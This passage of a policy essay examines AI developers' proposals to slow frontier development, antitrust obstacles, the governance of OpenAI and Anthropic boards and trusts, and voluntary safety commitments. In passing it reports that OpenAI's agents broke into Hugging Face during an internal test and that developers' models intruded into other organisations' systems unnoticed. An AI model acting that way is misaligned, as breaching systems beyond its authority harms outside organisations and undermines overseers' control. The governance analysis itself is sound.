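Altman agreed and made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. Endorsing a general slowdown also commits a developer to very little until somebody proposes a date and a limit.

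Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less convinced. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that labs already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will not buy a dangerous product. This fairly challenges the idea that safety always slows a company down, but it doesn't address harm to people who aren't customers.

In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they don't need anyone's permission. He is right that each may slow down alone, but being far ahead of everyone else does not help two companies that are level with each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the relevant gap is between first and second place.

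On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If true, this unilateral delay is some evidence against the strictest prisoner's dilemma, in which no developer would ever slow down alone. The evidence is modest because Anthropic could probably withstand a pause of a few months and outsiders do not know when the run would otherwise have started. Amodei still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable".

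He also believes that competition can make developers more careful, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which pushes others to race too. He notes that a company could set a good example from second place. That would demonstrate Anthropic's priorities more convincingly, though recruits and customers might pay less attention to a company that had fallen behind.

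### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics have noted that a general slowdown would suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race. His newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share listing. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would burden new companies more than established ones.

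These critics show that Anthropic could profit from its own proposal, but not that profit is the reason for it. Altman supported the proposal even though his company was behind on revenue. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Amodei's motives matter more in deciding who sets the terms, because a developer could choose limits that hurt its rivals more than itself. Karpf's conclusion that the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself holds even if Amodei is sincere.

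### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Even developers that trusted one another could face legal trouble for agreeing to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they rule some kinds illegal without considering the reasons for them, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause in developing and releasing models looks rather like such an agreement.

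Safety might not be a valid defense even if a court agreed to weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat a risk of catastrophe differently, but a developer would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

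Antitrust law creates the most legal risk for the agreements most likely to work. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models. Felstead finds little legal risk if each developer decides for itself, considerable risk if they sign a formal agreement, and a level in between if they have separate contracts with a shared auditor. Duties to notify, verify and punish would help keep developers to a pause, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, they are most likely to abandon a pause when each decides for itself, which is the legally safest version.

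Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow down. Lawyers disagree about whether such agreements are illegal. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who thinks that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have stressed shared safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect.

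*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei as seeking an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

Officials have mostly been unsympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work but offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which collects these responses, describes two narrower options. A company can ask the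 department to review a specific plan in advance, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance. In a 2014 policy, the agencies reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but that policy does not settle whether companies may agree on when to train or release a model.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that current laws, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give pacing agreements only partial protection from antitrust liability. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether pacing needed an exemption, and no agency is reported to have cleared a pacing agreement.

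In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged labs to pace development together, although such cooperation may be illegal. They wrote that it was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

The legal obstacle seems real, but developers may be exaggerating it. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together by April to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Sharing information about copying is legally safer than agreeing to limit output, but it shows that the labs will accept some legal risk to protect their own products. Taking Woodward up on his offer with a detailed plan would be a better test of the obstacle. If the department refused to clear the plan, the labs would have a much stronger case for an exemption.

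A broad exemption could also make developers less careful. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on emissions-reduction technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree to keep their safeguards at the legal minimum so that none had to spend more.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term, would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capability levels. Developers that obey such a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposals include a milder rule, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Either rule would also bind a developer that preferred to race while everyone else waited.

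## Who controls the developers, and what can their boards and trusts enforce?

Until a government passes such a law, a decision to stop has to come from inside a developer. At an ordinary company, the chief executive makes that decision, the board can replace the chief executive, and shareholders elect the board. Shareholders can also sue directors who neglect their duties, but directors owe those duties to the company and its owners, so a shareholder would struggle to win a case by arguing that the board had been careless about harm to other people.

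OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement. To see how much, it helps to ask who can stop a training run or a release, who can remove that person, and who can go to court if the company ignores its stated purpose.

### What must a public benefit corporation do?

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

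Public benefit corporation status mainly gives directors more freedom. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, note that managers of an ordinary company can get away with modestly or occasionally sacrificing profit for the public good. In a public benefit corporation, they can do it openly and repeatedly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the sale of Twitter as an example. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that, on Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right person.

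The directors could also have taken the money, because Delaware law permits such a board to choose profit over purpose, as Dorff and Whitmer (2025) point out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*. Fried and Reiter add that neither the statute nor the courts have established what directors should do when the three interests conflict.

Section 365 of Delaware's General Corporation Law also protects directors when they balance competing interests. Their decision satisfies their duties if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The balancing rule gives them no duty to outsiders who stand to benefit from the company's purpose. For example, Hugging Face might sue OpenAI over the damage to its systems, but it could not sue the directors for giving its interests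 too little weight.

Only shareholders who own enough stock, alone or together, can bring that claim. Section 367 sets the minimum at 2 percent of the shares in an unlisted company. In a company listed on a national exchange, it is 2 percent or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic was briefly worth $2 trillion when its shares began trading. Two percent of that would be $40 billion, so the minimum stake needed to sue is instead $2 million, which is one millionth of the company, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. Many pension funds own much more than that. OpenAI is not yet listed, so a plaintiff there would need about $25 billion of stock at its latest valuation. Few shareholders apart from Microsoft and OpenAI's own nonprofit could meet that minimum, so a listing would greatly increase the number of shareholders able to sue.

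The right to sue does not guarantee success. Suppose Anthropic's safety staff advised against releasing a model, and the board read their report, questioned the executives and approved the release because it expected the model to speed up medical research. If a pension fund then sued, it would probably lose, because the directors informed themselves, some sensible people would have made the same choice, and under the statute owning shares does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest.

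It would have a better case if the board had never asked for the report, or if a director had a private stake in the launch. Even a successful plaintiff might not get damages. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance properly has not acted in bad faith or disloyally, and those are the main grounds on which Delaware directors have to pay damages personally.

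Directors could use the same defense if Anthropic delayed a model for six months to be careful and a shareholder sued over the lost sales. Delaware law therefore lets directors put safety first but does very little to make them do it. Anthropic more or less conceded this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it explained that the legal form lets directors balance public and private interests without making them directly accountable for how they do so. The company created a trust to help fill that gap.

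### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. It could not raise enough from donations, so in 2019 it moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. Investors could earn only a limited multiple of what they put in. OpenAI told them it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

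OpenAI's directors had very broad legal power over the company. They could stop any project and dismiss any executive, and as far as Fried and Reiter can tell, their only obligation was to the mission. On 17 November 2023 they removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Press accounts suggest that concern about safety was part of the reason. Fried and Reiter accept that it may not have been, and that the directors may simply have disliked him.

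Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the subsidiary, heard the news only minutes before the public did. It and other investors pressed for Altman's return. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and his colleagues would join it to lead a new AI team. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors involved in removing Altman. On 22 November the board agreed to Altman's return as chief executive, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

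No court had overruled the board, but its legal power was of little use because the company consisted largely of people who could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* noted that the staff also had money at stake, because they held shares whose value the firing seemed likely to wreck.

Fried and Reiter draw a harsher lesson, saying the directors caused "double trouble" by endangering investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the press had described as among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to start competing companies. This is a fair description of what followed, but a single case cannot show how much of it the structure caused. The directors gave their biggest partner almost no warning and told the public very little about their reasons.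 A better-prepared board with the same powers might have kept the support of more of the staff.

### What can the OpenAI Foundation stop?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but no longer control it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has much of its operations, had to approve the change. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control, and it announced the final terms in October 2025.

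The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can veto certain large transactions and changes to the company's public purpose. Its Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI was briefing this committee after the July incident, and at least under the published terms, the committee can overrule the executives.

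It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. Its remit includes safety practices in model development, and it could probably insist on changes there, but the published terms mention only halting releases. The gap could matter, because a veto over releases would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

The company's board can dismiss Altman, and the Foundation can replace the board. Investors have much less power. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period. Under the shareholdings announced in October 2025, Microsoft held 27 of the 74 percent outside the Foundation, so the other investors could not reach two-thirds without it. If investors removed any directors, the Foundation could fill the empty seats with anyone it liked.

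The Foundation is not very independent of the company it supervises. It began with eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. A person who has just voted for a release as a company director is unlikely to veto it as a Foundation director. The attorneys general required the safety committee's chair to stay off the company's board, which makes the chair a little more independent of the company.

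They also appear to have secured an unusual rule in the company's charter that requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. This is much stricter than the normal duty to balance the two. If a board's minutes showed it weighing lost revenue in a safety decision, a plaintiff could point to a fairly definite breach. The rule also protects directors who follow it from claims that they cost shareholders money.

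Dorff and Whitmer, who had publicly opposed the original restructuring, wanted the charter to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. They got that for safety and security issues, but the ordinary balancing duty covers all other decisions. A decision about who can afford OpenAI's best models might fall under this weaker duty, although it plainly affects whether AI benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general defined safety and security issues to include everything the committee does and decides, so the committee may be able to bring a disputed question under the stricter mission-first rule by acting on it.

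The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation keeps directors who act against the mission, or if the safety committee fails to do its job. They are the only people in this arrangement whom the public can vote out, and only voters in two states can do so. Dorff and Whitmer asked for an enforcer with enough independence, resources and motivation, and suggested either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. California's attorney general has at least shown some motivation by naming the Foundation as a defendant in the suit over the July attack.

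Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the paper with Reiter, doubts that the 2025 terms restrain the directors any more than the old ones did. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the present board is unlikely to do anything crazy, but that a structure has to work for decades, under people not yet known. He also thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if the structure made it hard to list at a good price. OpenAI's listing is planned for 2027, so the attorneys general may have to answer such a request soon.

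### How much of Anthropic's board does the trust control?

After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing its trust, told TheWrap she thought it could (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*).

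*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped set up the trust, described it as a modest experiment. At the time, the trust chose only one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to gain a second seat and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trust now has five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock and include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

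The prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate votes from money:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
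| N | Business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share is a late addition. The first confidential draft of the prospectus did not mention one, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. Financial Express lists their ordinary holdings, which also carry votes, at about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. That is roughly a tenth of the company.

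The trust's majority depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. Ortutay explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, while the other shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control.

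If the trustees believed that Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they could not stop the release, and they could not dismiss him, as NDTV Profit notes. They could replace their own three directors with people who shared their concern, but those three would need a fourth vote, from the seventh director. The founders would have had to accept that director, and the trust could not remove the director without the agreement of the founders' committee. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust would lose four to three.

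The founders can't install an ally in the seventh seat either, because the trust chooses the nominee. The two sides have to agree on someone both can tolerate, which may be a good way to find a sensible tie-breaker. In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Fried said that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority but had not fundamentally altered how the company is governed. That seems right for ordinary business, but in an emergency, whether the trust has three certain votes or four could decide whether it can act at all.

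The 2023 design also let a supermajority of shareholders override the trust, and the required supermajority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch, and noted in May 2026 that Anthropic had not published its full details. Outsiders have found the terms hard to interpret. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a reading of an older charter, concluded that Anthropic could not disempower the trust as long as its special share existed. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. This is presumably one of the limited matters on which employees' Class E shares carry a vote.

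If he is right, the people who could defeat Anthropic's trust are much like those who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when the staff backed the chief executive. Anthropic's employees could use their votes rather than threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff had to. But they might also side with the trust. Some of them signed the July statement about slowing down, and the founders apparently could not override the trust without employees' support.

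The founders' extra votes have no expiry date and last until most of them have left, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The board will then divide into three groups of directors, each serving for three years, so that a hostile buyer could not replace everyone at a single election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. He doubts that this would do much for safety, because the trustees seem to him well suited to general governance rather than AI safety.

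Anthropic has also planned for someone with no commitment to its mission acquiring the trust's share. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the main constraint left would be the balancing duty, which shareholders can sue over and directors can usually satisfy. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has an agreement with it like the one with OpenAI.

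### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

The other large American developers belong to companies with more conventional structures. None of these companies is a public benefit corporation, so shareholders cannot enforce a duty to balance profit against public benefit. Google included "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay points out that the old motto was not legally binding.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares with extra votes. He can stop a training run, and other shareholders cannot remove him without his consent. In October Meta announced that it would give its shareholders new non-voting shares, which a founder can sell without losing any control. According to The Legal 500, a shareholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within days. The suit concerns who controls Meta and does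 not address whether Meta uses that control responsibly.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, listed this year with Elon Musk holding dominant voting power. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, objected in a letter to how much control he has.

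Anthropic spreads power fairly widely compared with Meta and SpaceX, since four founders have to agree before they can use their special share. If they can't agree, that share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's. Musk or Zuckerberg could act faster to stop a model he thought was too dangerous to finish, because he wouldn't need approval from a trust, a committee or another director, but nobody inside the company could make him stop if he weren't convinced of the danger.

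### Insulated from whom?

Anthropic defends its structure as protection from shareholders who want quick returns. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that the arrangement may lead to decisions that cost them money. A long pause in development would be expensive, and founders who cannot lose their seats over a bad quarter would find it easier to order one than directors who can. The founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which should make the share price matter somewhat less to them.

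This is a good argument if shareholders are the main people pushing for haste, but sometimes they push for more caution. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Zuckerberg's votes protected him from shareholders who wanted more caution, and a founder's votes at an AI developer could do the same.

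Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, told DT Next that Anthropic's founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves". His organisation represents shareholders, so he focuses on their loss of power, but the public has even less power. Someone who owns no Anthropic stock has no vote and no right to enforce the company's purpose, even if one of its models harms them. Sarah Kreps of Cornell worries that people in Silicon Valley may be too sure that their work is good for humanity to ask the right questions about it. If founders made that mistake, outsiders would find it very hard to correct them.

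Legal scholars have usually feared that the people guarding a company's mission will do too little to protect it, because the company keeps needing investors' money. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. Their main example, apart from OpenAI, is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about two decades. In 2021, the directors announced they would not renew the licence of the firm selling their ice cream in Israel.

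Several American states sold their Unilever holdings, and according to Gioino the company's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had cost Unilever's investors a lot of money and made the sales they opposed harder to end.

Fried and Reiter conclude that investors should be able to remove such guardians, who would then be less likely to go too far. Their evidence is two failures among the only three companies they found with this kind of structure, and one of those two had worked for twenty years. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Their argument is still persuasive as advice to investors, but much less so as advice to the public, because investors would be most tempted to remove guardians when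 caution was costing them the most. Fried and Reiter admit that this power weakens the guardians' ability to protect society.

Gadinis expects more from the publicity that comes with a stock market listing. A listed company has to report its finances and answer questions from many people, which he thinks could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure. This would help outsiders notice when the company broke its promises, but someone inside the company, or a willing court or government, would still have to act.

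Even a well-designed trust can restrain only its own company, so Fried and Reiter expect little benefit to society unless most developers adopt something similar. Few new developers seem likely to do so. When Sutskever and Murati founded their own companies after leaving OpenAI, neither installed guardians.

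## What have developers promised, and what did they do when it became costly?

Boards and trusts may have the power to stop a developer, but they need a standard for deciding when to use it. Developers have largely written that standard themselves, in codes of conduct that several signed at a government's request and in safety frameworks that each wrote alone. These promises are easy to keep until one of them delays a product, so the most useful evidence comes from the times when a developer had to choose between keeping a promise and releasing a product on time.

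### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, with help from outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining promises covered labelling AI-generated audio and images, reporting publicly on models' abilities and limits, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws on the same issues came into force.

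The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions that followed the original wording. The promise about weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company had cybersecurity measures for its weights, whether it had a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gave access only to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

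The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Scores differed a good deal between groups of signatories:

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 (7 companies) | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 (8 companies) | 45% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 13% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association (6 companies) | 74% |
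| Non-members (10 companies) | 41% |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories scored well because the promises suited the way they already worked. The first two groups both had more than 15 months to publish something, so lack of time does little to explain the second group's lower scores. But the first group consists of the Forum's six members plus Inflection, and Inflection scored only 37 percent, so signing early does not seem to have helped it much. The Forum's members are also large companies that publish a lot about their models, which earns points under this kind of scoring.

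The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent, but with eleven companies at zero and none earning more than two of the three points, it can't be higher than about 21 percent.) Someone who stole the weights could run the model without many of the developer's other precautions.

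A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, and a company may have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, so the others could probably have said more.

The method can also make a company look better than it is. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or images received full marks. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The 53 percent therefore measures what companies could document, and their conduct may have been better or worse.

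On individual questions, companies scored best where keeping the promise was also good for business. All sixteen described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources, so OpenAI did not get that point despite scoring highest overall. Even when a company kept a promise, nobody can tell whether the promise made any difference, because the company may have planned to do the same thing anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report after six months on what they did to meet each promise and what they changed because of it.

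### What the companies added in Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks. Gallagher reviewed what they did next in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to these policies. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. The company published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

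The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, is the latest broad assessment Gallagher cites. It found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that the frameworks' effectiveness was still uncertain and few outsiders had assessed whether companies followed them. Developers have mostly kept their promise to publish frameworks, which is easy to count. Their promise to follow those frameworks is weaker because each company can rewrite its own.

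### The White House accord of 2026

After a summer in which developers' models had broken into other organisations' systems, President Trump chose another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 he signed a one-page accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it describes four layers of control and audit:

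1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, looking especially at cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks whether this monitoring works and whether the company is fixing the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the same things.
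4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports from both and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The National Law Review points out that banks and listed companies already use arrangements like this, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The accord is also more concrete than the promises of 2023, because anyone with access to a company can find out whether it has hired an auditor, while it is hard to say whether it has done enough to "protect children".

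The accord omits most of what would make it enforceable. It includes no penalties and assigns no government agency to supervise compliance. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord does not specify what qualifications an auditor needs, what it must test, or what a board committee has to do when an auditor finds something serious. When asked whether the agreement was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding".

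Companies do not have to publish the results of their audits either. This is a serious gap because, as PYMNTS reported, some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had targeted never noticed. People who do not know that a model has harmed them cannot complain, so they depend on the developer to tell them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord. It argued that a flexible agreement could keep up with a fast-moving technology better than detailed rules, and that auditors might find faults before anyone was hurt. It liked that companies could choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It said that if something did go wrong, the audits would help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake. It also thought regulators might be able to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

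But Cato worried that a new developer that had not signed would not have to do any of this, and that smaller companies had no say in rules that might later govern them. It was also concerned that the government had not defined its own powers. Officials could punish a company if they judged that its controls were not "robust" enough, with little need to justify their decision.

Opponents thought the accord asked far too little of the companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). In NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. He expects the consequences of such incidents to get worse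 as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said in the same article that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Few of these critics object to internal controls, audits or board committees as such. They object that a company can leave one out without breaking any law, and Cato admits that it does not know what would happen if one did. The accord says it may "make sense" to turn its four steps into law over time. Until then, the accord's value depends on whether the companies carry out those steps.

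By early December the companies had agreed on deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that by the end of the year each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

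If the companies meet these deadlines, it will be hard to know how much the accord influenced them. NEPM noted that they were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to. OpenAI, for example, already had a safety committee. The companies may also comply partly because they fear stricter rules. They have reason to look diligent in January because Jay Clayton, who heads the president's new task force on AI, has to submit recommendations around the start of February. In October he said that the government was considering making developers report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

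### How a safety framework is supposed to work

A developer's own safety framework sets rules in advance, much as a bridge operator decides in calm weather what wind speed will close the bridge, so that nobody has to argue about it during a storm. The developer picks a danger, such as a model that helps criminals break into well-defended computer systems, and describes how capable a model would have to be to pose it, which is called the capability threshold. The developer then tests each new model, and if one reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going any further.

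OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such thresholds. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a "Critical" one needs them during development. This difference matters because a very capable model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

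A developer that tests its own systems is tempted to interpret the results generously when a bad result could lose it revenue. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic gave in to that pressure.

Gallagher describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a developer released a model even though its framework seemed to require something more.

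In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High for cyberattacks. On Gallagher's reading, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and another outside analyst, Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

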